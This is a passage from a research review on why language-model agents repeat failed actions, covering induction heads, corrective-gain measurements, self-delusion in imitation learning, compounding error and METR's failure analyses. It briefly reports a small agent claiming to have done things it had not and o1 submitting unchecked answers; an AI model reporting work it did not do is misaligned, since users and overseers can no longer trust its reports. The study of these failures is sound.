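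Only about 0.02% of sentences in the model's training text repeated the one before, so the model did not learn to repeat itself from people doing so. Xu and colleagues suspect that copying is an easy shortcut, since names and set phrases recur in ordinary writing. They fine-tuned the model on artificially repeated sentences, with a penalty for assigning them high probability. It then repeated itself much less and predicted normal text as well as before.

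### Induction heads

Researchers have found a part of the network that does this kind of copying. Nearly all current language models contain attention heads, components that pick out earlier tokens and bring information forward from them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that complete the pattern

[A][B] … [A] → [B]

If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the model is more likely to predict B when A appears again. Two attention heads in different layers produce this behavior together. One head records, at each token, which token came before it. When the model reaches the second A, the other head, called the induction head, uses these records to find the B that followed the first A and raises B's probability. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction heads favor "sat", then "on", and so on to the end of the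 sentence. A and B can be any tokens, which is consistent with the result on random strings.

Induction heads also seem to help models with useful work, such as following examples in a prompt, so developers can't simply remove them. When Olsson and colleagues switched off these heads in small models, the models made much less use of earlier text, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on somewhat bigger models, which had to predict patterns in made-up token sequences. Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did far worse than before but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. None of these models was running as an agent, so the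 link from induction heads to agent loops is an inference.

### How a scaffold supplies the text to copy

A ReAct-style scaffold adds every action to the prompt exactly as the model wrote it, usually under the same label. Suppose the label is "Action:" and the last action was a failed attempt to download an article. When the scaffold asks for the next step, the prompt ends in "Action:" again. The label is A, and the first token of the old download command is B. If the model writes B, it can copy the next token in the same way. Each failed repeat then adds another copy of the command to the prompt. The error message should discourage repetition, so the outcome depends on which influence is stronger.

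A model can copy plans as well as tool calls, so copying could explain both Finance-GPT's repeated plan and the cabinet loop. It might also contribute to runs that never finish, because a command that ends the run cannot have appeared earlier in that run. Unless the prompt includes an example of that command, copying can only make other commands more likely.

### Corrective gain

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how the record of a failure changes the next action. The method freezes a run just before an action that will fail. Call the prompt at that point *C*, the failing action *a*, and the error message *e*. The corrective gain is

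*G* = log P(*a* | *C*) − log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *e*)

*G* is the log-probability of the failed action before the attempt, minus its log-probability once the prompt includes a record of the attempt and the error. A positive *G* means the record made a repeat less likely, as the scaffold's designer would hope, and a negative *G* means it made a repeat more likely. Gumaan uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, and a rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.

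A further prompt separates copying from the meaning of the error. In it, the same action is followed by a neutral message *n*, such as "Call recorded", that gives no sign of success or failure. Then

copying term = log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *n*) − log P(*a* | *C*)

meaning term = log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *e*) − log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *n*)

and the two add up to −*G*. Take an invented case in which the model gives a bad call a 2% probability before the attempt, 10% after the call and a neutral message, and 8% after the call and an error. The copying term is log(10/2), or about 1.61. The meaning term is log(8/10), or about −0.22. The corrective gain is log(2/8), or about −1.39. This model does respond to the error, which brings the probability down from 10% to 8%. But the call is still four times as likely as it was before it failed.

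### Results for six small models

Gumaan tested six chat-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Most of the tests used a simulated office with twelve tools for things like files, contacts and calendars. Gumaan produced failures by breaking correct tool calls in one of eight ways, such as misspelling the tool's name, leaving out an argument or writing a date in the wrong format. Every model was therefore given errors constructed in the same way, whether or not it would have made them itself.

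The corrective gain was negative for all six, averaging −17.38 nats per call, or −1.03 nats per token. Gumaan describes this as multiplying the odds of each token by 2.8 (strictly, the token's probability grows by this factor, on a geometric average). The table also gives the probability of the failed call relative to three alternatives: the correct call and two other wrong ones. The last column is the share of cases in which greedy decoding would have repeated the failed call token for token.

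| Model | Gain per token (nats) | Repeat probability before → after | Exact repeats under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −1.21 | 0.14 → 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −0.93 | 0.12 → 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.94 | 0.01 → 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.47 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.92 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.71 | 0.05 → 0.48 | 27% |
| Average | −1.03 | 0.06 → 0.54 | 19% |

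The rise from 0.06 to 0.54 leaves out everything else a model could write, so it does not mean that the models would repeat more than half of their failed calls. The exact repeats are a better guide to behavior, and nearly all of them come from the SmolLM2 family. Two of the other three models never repeated the call exactly, although their gains were just as negative.

The copying term accounted for 83% of the effect. The meaning term was small and had the wrong sign in the office tests, where the error message made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. In a second set of tests, three of the models had to repair short Python programs and received real Python error messages. These messages discouraged repeats slightly, but the copying effect was many times larger. The gain per token was again about −1 nat.

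Some of the rise comes from copying text that the correct and failed calls share. The two usually differ by a single name or value, and the correct call's log-probability also rose, by 4.3 nats on average. But the failed call's rose by 13 nats more.

Gumaan then varied how the scaffold recorded the failure. The length of the error message made no measurable difference, even when the long version named the argument the model should have used. Quoting the failed call inside the error message made a repeat 0.71 nats more likely. Compared with one failure, two failures of the same call made another repeat 3.33 nats more likely, and three made it 4.03 nats more likely. The likelihood rose by less with each added copy, which resembles the curve Xu and colleagues found for plain sentences, although here an error message followed every copy.

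The constructed errors limit what these figures imply for real agents. Before the failed attempt was in the context, greedy decoding produced none of these errors, so the models were reading mistakes they would not have made at that point. In a real loop under greedy decoding, the failed action was already the most probable text when the model first wrote it, and a token that starts at 60% can't become 2.8 times as likely. For such an agent, it matters more whether the error message makes another action the most probable, and testing that requires letting the agent make its own mistakes.

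### Four remedies

Gumaan did this with one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 24 office tasks with up to six steps each and greedy decoding. The standard scaffold kept every failed call in the prompt. Four others each changed one thing:

- The scaffold replaced the failed call with a short description, such as a note that an argument was badly formatted, without quoting the call.
- The scaffold left the prompt alone but banned the text of failed calls at decoding, by blocking the last token of any sequence that would complete one.
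- The instructions told the model not to repeat a call that had failed.
- The scaffold deleted the failed step, so the model tried again from the earlier prompt.

Gumaan also combined the description with the ban. A run counted as ending in a loop if it used up all its steps and repeated an action.

| Scaffold | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop |
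|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Ban at decoding | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| "Do not repeat" | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Failed step deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |

The ban clearly reduced repetition. The description probably did too, though with so few tasks the 95% interval for the change just includes zero. In the earlier measurements, the description removed 76% of the rise in repeat probability, and a bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well. The improvement therefore apparently came from removing the quoted call rather than from the wording of the note.

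Neither remedy helped the agent solve more tasks. Only the "do not repeat" instruction did, with 14 of 24 tasks solved, compared with 10 for the standard scaffold. It was unclear whether the instruction affected repetition, and in the earlier measurements it had barely changed the probability of a repeat. Gumaan doesn't claim to know why it helped.

One task shows why stopping the repeats was not enough. Gumaan chose it because it had the most repeats under the standard scaffold. The model had to convert 88 kilometers to miles and save the answer in a file. It converted the distance correctly but wrote the number in a form the file tool rejected, then sent the same faulty command on all five remaining steps. With the ban in place, it kept the faulty command and attached pieces of the error message to it. With the description, it again sent the same command five times. In 18% of its actions,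 the model also wrote prose where the scaffold required a tool call, sometimes claiming to have done something it had not.

Deleting the failed step more than doubled the repetition. The model received the same prompt as before the failure, and greedy decoding gave the same answer. This is a problem for the view that copying fully explains repetition, because the prompt contained no failed call to copy. The task and the list of tools were enough to make the model choose the wrong command each time. Gumaan concludes that the prompt after a failure has to differ from the prompt before it, but not by including the failed action. This advice covers only failed calls, since a record of a completed call can keep an agent from doing the same work twice. Sampling at a higher temperature might also have broken these repeats, but Gumaan did not test it.

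### A puzzle that went better with false observations

An experiment with a mechanical puzzle supports the idea that new material in the prompt can break a loop, even if the material is wrong. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) used OpenAI's o1 to control a robot arm that could move four joints on a board. Whether a joint can move depends on the positions of the others, and o1 had 20 steps to work out these dependencies and move a target joint. It received photographs of the board in some trials and an exact text description in others.

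With either photographs or the exact text, o1 solved 80% of the ten trials, but it reached that level in 11 steps with photographs and 15 with text. It did so even though it misjudged the result of about 22% of its moves from the photographs, against 5% from the text. Zenkri and Brock wondered whether the mistakes were helping.

Zenkri and Brock tested this in a simulation with GPT-4o, which received only text. The simulation had a set probability of reporting the opposite of what the last move had done. Without false reports, GPT-4o solved 23.3% of trials. With 40% false reports, it solved about 2.85 times as many, or roughly two thirds, but success fell at higher levels. They counted a loop whenever a sequence of at least three moves occurred twice in a trial. Loops appeared in about 80% of trials without false reports and were about 26% less common at the 40% level. Conditions with more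 loops tended to have fewer successes (a correlation of −0.69).

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With only four joints, even an agent that moved them at random for 20 steps would repeat some three-move sequence in roughly three trials out of four. Successful trials also end early, which leaves less time for a sequence to recur, so they would contain fewer loops even if loops did no harm. The jump in success is harder to dismiss, because each level of false reports had 30 trials.

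Copying the text of past actions can't fully explain the jump, because those actions stayed in the prompt at every level of noise. Zenkri and Brock point out that a joint that fails to move doesn't change the board, so the model receives the same observation again, with nothing new to lead it to a different action. A false report changes the prompt, but it may also just make the agent's moves more random, which would help in a small puzzle that rewards trying different combinations.

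### Whether larger models do the same

The largest model in Gumaan's tests had 1.7 billion parameters, and within each model family, the effect was smaller in larger models. Gumaan fitted a line to the six results that would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but that point ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which one model is left out. Gumaan rightly declines to treat the line as a forecast.

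*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, also with greedy decoding, and found quite different behavior. Some of the errors in the tests were temporary, such as a dropped connection, so the right response was to repeat the call. When the scaffold passed on the error in the usual way, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of these cases. If the models had a strong tendency to copy their last call, they should have handled these cases easily.

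Woo and colleagues also compared keeping the failed call in the prompt with replacing it by a note and a sentence of advice. For most models the choice made almost no difference on average, but two Llama models did much worse when the call was removed. When an error could not be fixed and the agent should have stopped, Llama-3.3-70B stopped 95% of the time with the usual prompt and 2% of the time with the replacement. It stopped every time when the scaffold kept the failed call and added the same note in a new message after it. The note listed the call's arguments, so this does not test Gumaan's remedy exactly, but it does show that removing failed calls from the prompt is unsafe as a general rule.

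Other results suggest that larger models do imitate their own earlier output. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that a model writing a new reply pays particular attention to the words at the same position in its earlier replies, as if those were examples to follow. They ran agents in eight environments with different amounts of history. Qwen3-8B scored 54.4 on average with the full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. It scored 68.9 when the scaffold let the history grow to 12 rounds and then cut it back to one. GPT-4o-mini improved less, from 64.6 with the full history to 71.1 with periodic cuts, and it did better with the full history in a household game. The agents ran at a temperature of 0.8, so greedy decoding was not the cause. However, the scores measure success rather than looping, and shorter prompts can help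 for other reasons.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of a model's past mistakes from that of a long prompt. At each turn, the models they tested looked up a number and added it to a running total. The researchers replaced some of the earlier answers with wrong ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the earlier answers were all correct, but they made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers grew, so size did not remove the effect, at least for arithmetic slips. Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have weakened the models' habit of continuing the text in front of them, or that the models may have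 worked out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the prompt.

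## Third view: models trained for conversation had never been trained on their own actions

If reinforcement learning can weaken a model's tendency to continue the text in front of it, the chat-tuned models of 2023 may have looped because they lacked that kind of training. On this view, a capable model in a sound scaffold could still get stuck, because nothing in its training resembled the tenth step of an agent run.

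In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that people wrote, and much of that text is finished work. A tutorial gives the command that worked and leaves out the ones the writer tried first. Forum threads and bug reports contain failures, but usually one person posts an error and another answers it. Pretraining text probably includes few long records of one author trying a command, reading the error, and trying something else.

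Chat tuning then rewards replies that people like. The user reads the reply and decides what to do next, so the model doesn't have to check whether its advice worked or declare the task finished. This would account for all three patterns in the early reports, including the repeated plans. A five-point plan is a good answer to someone who asks for help with investing, because that person will carry it out. Finance-GPT had no one to carry out its plan, so it wrote the plan again.

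### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

OpenAI's published accounts support part of this argument. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a sibling of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these responses. The contractors also ranked several responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model received a customer's prompt and wrote one response, the second model scored it, and the episode ended.

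The prompts mostly asked for text. Of those used for the rankings, 45.6% asked the model to generate something, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% asked for brainstorming. None of the named categories involves tools, but 3.5% of the prompts were classed as "other".

OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods, starting from a GPT-3.5 model and adding conversations in which trainers wrote both sides. For the rankings, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random and had trainers rank alternatives to it. The score therefore measured the quality of a single message, not whether the conversation reached a goal. But the messages before it included the chatbot's own, so the model probably had some practice at continuing after its own mistakes, at least when a person had pointed them out.

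GPT-4's training is less certain. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) again describes demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning, but omits further details of the training method and data, so one can only infer that GPT-4 was not trained on agent runs. The timing of OpenAI's products fits this inference. OpenAI released function calling, which lets a developer describe tools for the model to call, on 13 June 2023 (Willison, 2023), two and a half months after AutoGPT came out. The Alignment Research Center also had no version fine-tuned for the purpose when it tested early versions of GPT-4 as an autonomous agent, and OpenAI acknowledged that such fine-tuning could have changed the results.

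Both models had trained on their own output, because reinforcement learning scores responses that the model writes. But they apparently hadn't trained on sequences of their own actions and the results.

### Conditioning and intervention

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gave a theoretical reason why this gap might matter. The argument depends on the difference between seeing someone make a choice and making it yourself.

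Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a farmer's sprinkler, whose use depends on the season. Suppose the farmer runs it mainly in the dry months. A visitor who finds it running can infer that it is probably a dry month, but a visitor who turns it on learns nothing about the month from seeing it run. Statisticians call the first case conditioning and write it P(month | sprinkler on). They call the second an intervention and write it P(month | do(sprinkler on)), which equals P(month), the probability without any information about the sprinkler.

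A language model always conditions its predictions on the text so far. This is correct when a person wrote that text, because people's words and actions carry information about what they know, but it can go wrong when the model wrote it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the prompt for the next token. In a text by a knowledgeable person, it would be good evidence that Maxwell is the author, so the model continues as if it were true.

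### The prize-or-frog problem

Ortega and colleagues reduce this to an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert is told which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert was told.

The model is a perfect predictor. It gives each box a 50% chance of being the expert's choice. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

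Now let the model choose. It has no information, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then conditions on that choice as it would on the expert's,

P(prize in 1 | opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the chances that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 1 or box 2. The model is now certain of finding the prize, and it would have been just as certain had it picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. If the model treats its choice as an intervention, the expert's habits drop out of the calculation:

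P(prize in 1 | do(opens 1)) = P(prize in 1) = ½

The mistake occurs because the records omit what the expert was told. If they had included it, and the model had also received it before choosing, the two calculations would agree.

### How a failed attempt can raise confidence

The original problem ends after one choice and has no noise, so it contains no loop. Ortega and colleagues note that the result also holds when the expert and the observations are unreliable, and this version can produce repetition. In this example, with invented numbers, the expert picks the right box 90% of the time, and each try of a box gives a report of its contents that is correct 80% of the time. The contents never change, and the model can try any number of times. It tries box 1, and the report is "frog".

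If the model conditions on its own choice, the odds that the prize is in box 1 rather than box 2 are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 9 × 0.25 = 2.25

The first factor treats the choice as an expert's, which favors box 1 by nine to one. The second factor, from the bad report, favors box 2 by four to one. Together they give odds of 2.25 to one for box 1, so the model's probability for box 1 rises from 50% to 69%. After a second failure, the odds are 2.25², or 5.06, to one, and the probability is 84%. If the model treats its choices as interventions, only the reports count, and the probability falls to 20% after the first failure and 6% after the second.

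An imitator picks box 1 as often as the expert would, given these probabilities:

| Failed tries of box 1 | Conditioning: prize in box 1 | Conditioning: tries box 1 next | Intervention: prize in box 1 | Intervention: tries box 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 65% | 20% | 26% |
| 2 | 84% | 77% | 6% | 15% |
| 3 | 92% | 84% | 2% | 11% |

Under greedy decoding, the conditioning model would never try box 2, however many bad reports it received.

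This calculation assumes that the expert's choices depend only on where the prize is, so each choice of box 1 counts as new evidence. If the expert had no inside knowledge and chose only from earlier reports, the choices would add no evidence beyond those reports, and conditioning would give the same 20% and 6% as intervention. The result also depends on the expert being more reliable than the reports. If the expert were right only 70% of the time, the odds after one failure would be (0.7 / 0.3) × 0.25, or about 0.58, and the model would give box 2 the higher probability.

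### Imitators that get stuck

Ortega and colleagues simulated a longer version with five slot-machine arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulled the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. With these figures, even a pull that pays nothing doubles the odds a conditioning imitator gives to that arm, rather than any other, being the best. They print three runs of this imitator, each 20 pulls long. In one, it pulled arm 3, then arm 4, then arm 3 eighteen times in a row, although arm 1 was the best and arm 3 paid out only five times. In another, it mostly pulled arm 2. In the third, it settled on the best arm. In all three runs where the imitator treated its pulls as interventions, it tried several arms and ended up mostly on the best one.

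*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar five-arm problem over 2,000 steps and many levels of noise. An imitator trained only on the expert's records either learned to match the expert or never stopped pulling its first arm, and a small change in the noise could switch it from one outcome to the other. The imitator was less likely to get stuck when the expert was less reliable, as the arithmetic for the two boxes predicts. The paper also proved that on-policy methods, which train the learner on its own attempts, can avoid the problem when the learner has enough information to work out the right arm.

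Engineers had seen such repetition in self-driving cars well before language-model agents. Swamy and colleagues cite several projects in which a program trained on human driving kept repeating its last steering, braking or acceleration command, and they call this latching. A human driver may understand more of the scene than the car's sensors capture, so the driver's past actions contain useful information that the program's own past actions lack.

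Repetition can also be a shortcut that training rewards directly. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) gives a sequence of expert actions in which a program that always repeats the previous action gets all but one right. For example, a driver waiting at a red light does the same thing in every video frame until the light changes. The paper suggests that imitators learn to repeat actions when the expert's actions change little from one moment to the next and the learner can recover the past actions from its input. A scaffold meets the second condition because it lists past actions in the prompt. Xu and colleagues found that a sentence in ordinary text almost never repeats the one before it, so ordinary text fits the first condition poorly, at least for exact repeats.

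### Compounding error

A model that learns by imitation can also get stuck without misreading its own actions. Demonstrations show what an expert does in the situations an expert gets into. When the model makes a mistake, it may reach a situation the demonstrations never covered. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything it has seen. Researchers call this compounding error.

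For a language-model agent, the unfamiliar situation is a prompt that contains its own failures. An expert demonstrating how to save an article would download it and move on, so the demonstration wouldn't include a prompt with four failed downloads. A model trained only on such demonstrations would have to guess what to do after the fourth failure.

The cost grows faster than the length of the task. Suppose a learner makes a mistake at 1% of steps and never recovers. On a 10-step task it spends an average of about half a step off course, or 5% of the task. On a 100-step task it spends about 37 steps off course. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves a general bound for plain imitation of an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. The expected loss is at most proportional to

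*SH*² / *N*

where *S* is the number of possible situations, *H* the number of steps and *N* the number of demonstrations. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound, so it takes four times as many demonstrations to bring it back down. This is an upper limit, and a learner that can undo its mistakes may do much better.

Enough demonstrations should therefore reduce compounding error, especially if some show an expert recovering from a mistake. But according to Ortega and colleagues, self-delusion persists no matter how capable the model is or how much data it has, as long as the expert's actions depend on information the model lacks. More demonstrations would make the model better at predicting experts, but it would still treat its own guesses as the experts' actions.

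Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The first ten settings of the code were the same in every game, and the last five were random. A small model learned from experts who knew the whole code. Because the experts never had to try a switch twice, the model learned to expect the lock to open as soon as it had set the last five, although it was only guessing. They then fine-tuned the model on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures. A measure of the error in its expectation fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773, but its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still did not know the code.

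Douglas and colleagues describe a related fault that makes agents too cautious. In their card game, a player who starts with a heart has a 50% chance of winning whatever they play next, while a player who starts with a diamond wins only by playing two more diamonds. Always playing diamonds therefore guarantees a win. But among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners start with a heart. A model trained on those players' games and asked to act like a winner therefore starts with a heart two times in three, because it predicts that later moves will be as random as those in its data. This could make an agent avoid plans that need several correct steps in a row, but they did not test it on agents like AutoGPT.

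### Does the theory apply to agent loops?

None of these experiments involved a language-model agent stuck in a loop. Ortega and colleagues discuss language models, but they invented their opening dialogue, in which a fast-food chatbot keeps returning to cheeseburgers after a customer says the menu is tacos. Douglas and colleagues used small models trained on games and left full-scale language models for later work.

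*Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024) reports a closer test, in which language models chose repeatedly between two options with noisy payoffs. The models tended to commit to one option after a few steps, even when both had the same average payoff. Self-delusion predicts this, since a model would treat each choice as evidence for the option chosen, but copying predicts it too. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by showing a model the same list of past choices and changing who it is told made them, for example an informed expert or a random number generator. A model that reasons correctly should give weight to the choices only when they are attributed to the expert, while a model that merely copies would repeat them in both cases.

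Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs of real agents by hand and estimated that the agent's own earlier output misled it in roughly 48% of failures in the household game ALFWorld, 33% in a shopping test and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. In some of these runs, the agent misjudged its progress. In others, it noticed a failure but blamed the wrong cause. These cases resemble self-delusion, but Sinha and colleagues caution that deciding which steps count as correct is a matter of judgment, and they did not separate self-delusion from copying as an explanation.

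A model can repeat a mistake without holding a false belief. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b moved through a small grid with walls. In three selected cases, it walked into a wall although it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Its prompt contained no earlier moves, so it could not have mistaken its own moves for an expert's. These three cases don't show how common the problem is. Self-delusion also can't explain the repeats that occurred in Gumaan's tests after the scaffold had deleted the failed step, because the prompt no longer contained an action to misread.

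The theory is also limited, as Ortega and colleagues point out, because sufficiently informative observations outweigh whatever the model wrongly infers from its own actions. If reports were right 99% of the time, one failure would lower the probability for box 1 to about 8%, even under conditioning. Most error messages are at least that reliable. Self-delusion is therefore more plausible when the feedback is vague, as it was when gpt-3.5-turbo asked about cabinet 2 and was told that cabinet 1 was closed.

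Some chat-tuned models did recover from clear errors. In an example in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, an early version of the model had to find and buy a chemical similar to a leukemia drug. It sent a compound's name to a tool that accepted only SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, and the tool returned an error. The model then wrote that it needed the SMILES string and immediately switched to a tool that could look it up. This is limited evidence of recovery, because OpenAI chose the example to illustrate a risk and the instructions had described the lookup tool, which made the right move easier to find.

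GPT-4 also recovered in the soap task, and it did far better than gpt-3.5-turbo across AgentBench's household tasks. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, it trained both models in much the same way, so a lack of agent training does not explain the difference. The difference could come from undisclosed training on agent runs or from GPT-4's greater general ability.

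## Fourth view: the models were too weak to find another way

The scaffold requires an action on every cycle, so a model has to write something even when it has no good option. If a repair fails and the model can't work out why, the action that was most probable before the failure may still be the most probable one afterwards. On this view, a model loops because it can't find a better step, so looping should become rarer as models' general reasoning improves, whether or not developers train them on agent runs.

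Liu and colleagues took this view of their AgentBench results, interpreting the many runs that reached the round limit as a sign of "weak reasoning and decision-making abilities". Yao and colleagues had earlier classed repetition as a reasoning error, because their model failed to work out the action that would have ended the loop. The view could also explain why Gumaan's small model did not solve more tasks when the scaffold banned repeats of failed calls, since the model still did not know the right call.

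Larger models are not necessarily more able. The PaLM model that Yao and colleagues used had 540 billion parameters and still looped. Liu and colleagues were surprised to find that Llama 2 chat models with 13 and 70 billion parameters had almost the same overall score, 0.77 and 0.78, against 4.01 for GPT-4. They reran the tests and got the same result. They explain it by saying that Meta trained both models on 2 trillion tokens, which was too few for the larger one.

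### Failed runs by GPT-4 and o1

The most direct comparison of a weaker and a stronger model comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 1106, from November 2023, and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model, and gave each run one label. "Repeating failed actions" meant that the agent kept doing something that made no progress, such as running a command that produced an error, without trying another approach. "Premature abandonment" meant that it stopped midway and submitted a nonsensical or unchecked answer.

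| Cause of failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 (39%) | 2 (6%) |
| Premature abandonment | 8 (26%) | 16 (50%) |
| Incorrect mental math or reasoning | 6 (19%) | 7 (22%) |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 (13%) | 6 (19%) |
| Other | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

The share of failures due to repetition fell by 32 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 51 points. The samples are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

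The 24-point rise in abandonment is less certain, with an interval of roughly 0 to 45 points. Each run has only one label, so part of the rise follows automatically from the fall in repetition failures. Without the repetition failures, abandonment accounts for 8 of GPT-4's remaining 19 failures (42%) and 16 of o1's 30 (53%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. These counts are therefore weak evidence that o1 gave up in situations where GPT-4 would have looped.

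Kwa and colleagues point out that o1 solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. If hard tasks cause more looping, the fall from 39% to 6% understates the improvement. But the two samples cover different tasks, and some may offer fewer chances to repeat a command.

The two models also ran in different scaffolds. GPT-4 wrote one command at a time and the scaffold ran it. In the other scaffold, o1 wrote a plan, then three commands based on the plan and, for variety, three that ignored it. It scored all six commands twice, and the scaffold ran the one with the best average, so a repeated command had to outscore five alternatives. Kwa and colleagues used this scaffold because o1 seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback, so in the simpler scaffold o1 might have looped in more than two of its 32 failures.

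Training changed as well. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned through large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and it also "learns to try a different approach when the current one isn't working". An agent needs much the same skill to leave a loop. The announcement mentions no training on tool use or agent runs, though OpenAI may have done some. The comparison therefore can't show whether o1 looped less because it was more capable in general, because OpenAI had trained it to switch approaches, or because its scaffold offered alternatives.

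The scaffold problem doesn't affect some of Kwa and colleagues' other observations. They found that models got better at recovering from mistakes starting with GPT-4o, which ran in the same scaffold as GPT-4. In one debugging task, a GPT-4 Turbo agent put a misplaced backslash in a Python file and never managed to fix it. A version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet also broke the file. Several patches left it with duplicated code and indentation errors, but the model then rewrote the file from scratch. These are selected examples rather than counts, and training could explain them just as well as ability.

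### Repetition in long reasoning

A mechanism for this view comes from work on reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Pipis, Garg and colleagues gave such models problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

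Under greedy decoding, smaller models looped more. Among Qwen models trained on the reasoning of the larger model DeepSeek-R1, the looping rate was 76% at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of responses, while the model whose reasoning it was trained on looped in 4%. If OpenThinker3-1.5B had learned that model's behavior perfectly, it would have looped no more often. Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a key cause.

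Harder problems also led to more looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception and looped more on easy problems, because they often found the answer and then repeated that they would now present it. A lack of ideas for solving the problem can't explain this kind of looping, which resembles the AutoGPT run that saved five campfire songs and kept going.

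Pipis and colleagues also tested directly whether a more capable model would have found a way out. In one problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to pair up twelve letters but kept explaining that each pair is in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text where the final loop began and had both the small model and its teacher continue from there. The small model looped in all five of its continuations, and the teacher looped in none. They then sampled 50 longer continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, as judge, found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the small model's.

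Both models continued the same text, so the difference came from the models. But on another problem, where the small model had already repeated itself many times, the teacher also got stuck in all five continuations. A capable model may avoid starting a loop but be unable to leave one that is well under way, which fits the finding that repetition reinforces itself.

### A hard step next to an easy one

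Why would a model that can't find the right step repeat itself rather than try something at random? Pipis and colleagues give a short argument. Suppose the training data contains *n* equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct action. The expert takes that action with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise takes an easy action that is the same in every situation. A learner that can't tell the situations apart fits the data best by assigning

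P(easy action) = *p*

P(each correct action) = (1 − *p*) / *n*

For example, an expert programmer might make the right edit 70% of the time and reread the file 30% of the time. Suppose there are five kinds of bug, each needing a different edit. A model that can't tell them apart gives each edit a probability of 0.7 / 5, or 14%, and rereading 30%. With greedy decoding, the model therefore rereads the file, although the expert usually makes an edit. Rereading changes nothing, so the model faces the same choice again. Even three kinds of bug would be enough to make rereading the most probable action.

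Pipis and colleagues checked this by training small models from scratch on a maze-like task. A path leads from a start point to a junction, where it splits into five branches with an endpoint on each, and the model must reach a given endpoint. In the training examples, the walker moved toward the goal 70% of the time and jumped back to the start the other 30%. Only the junction is difficult, because every other point has a single way forward.

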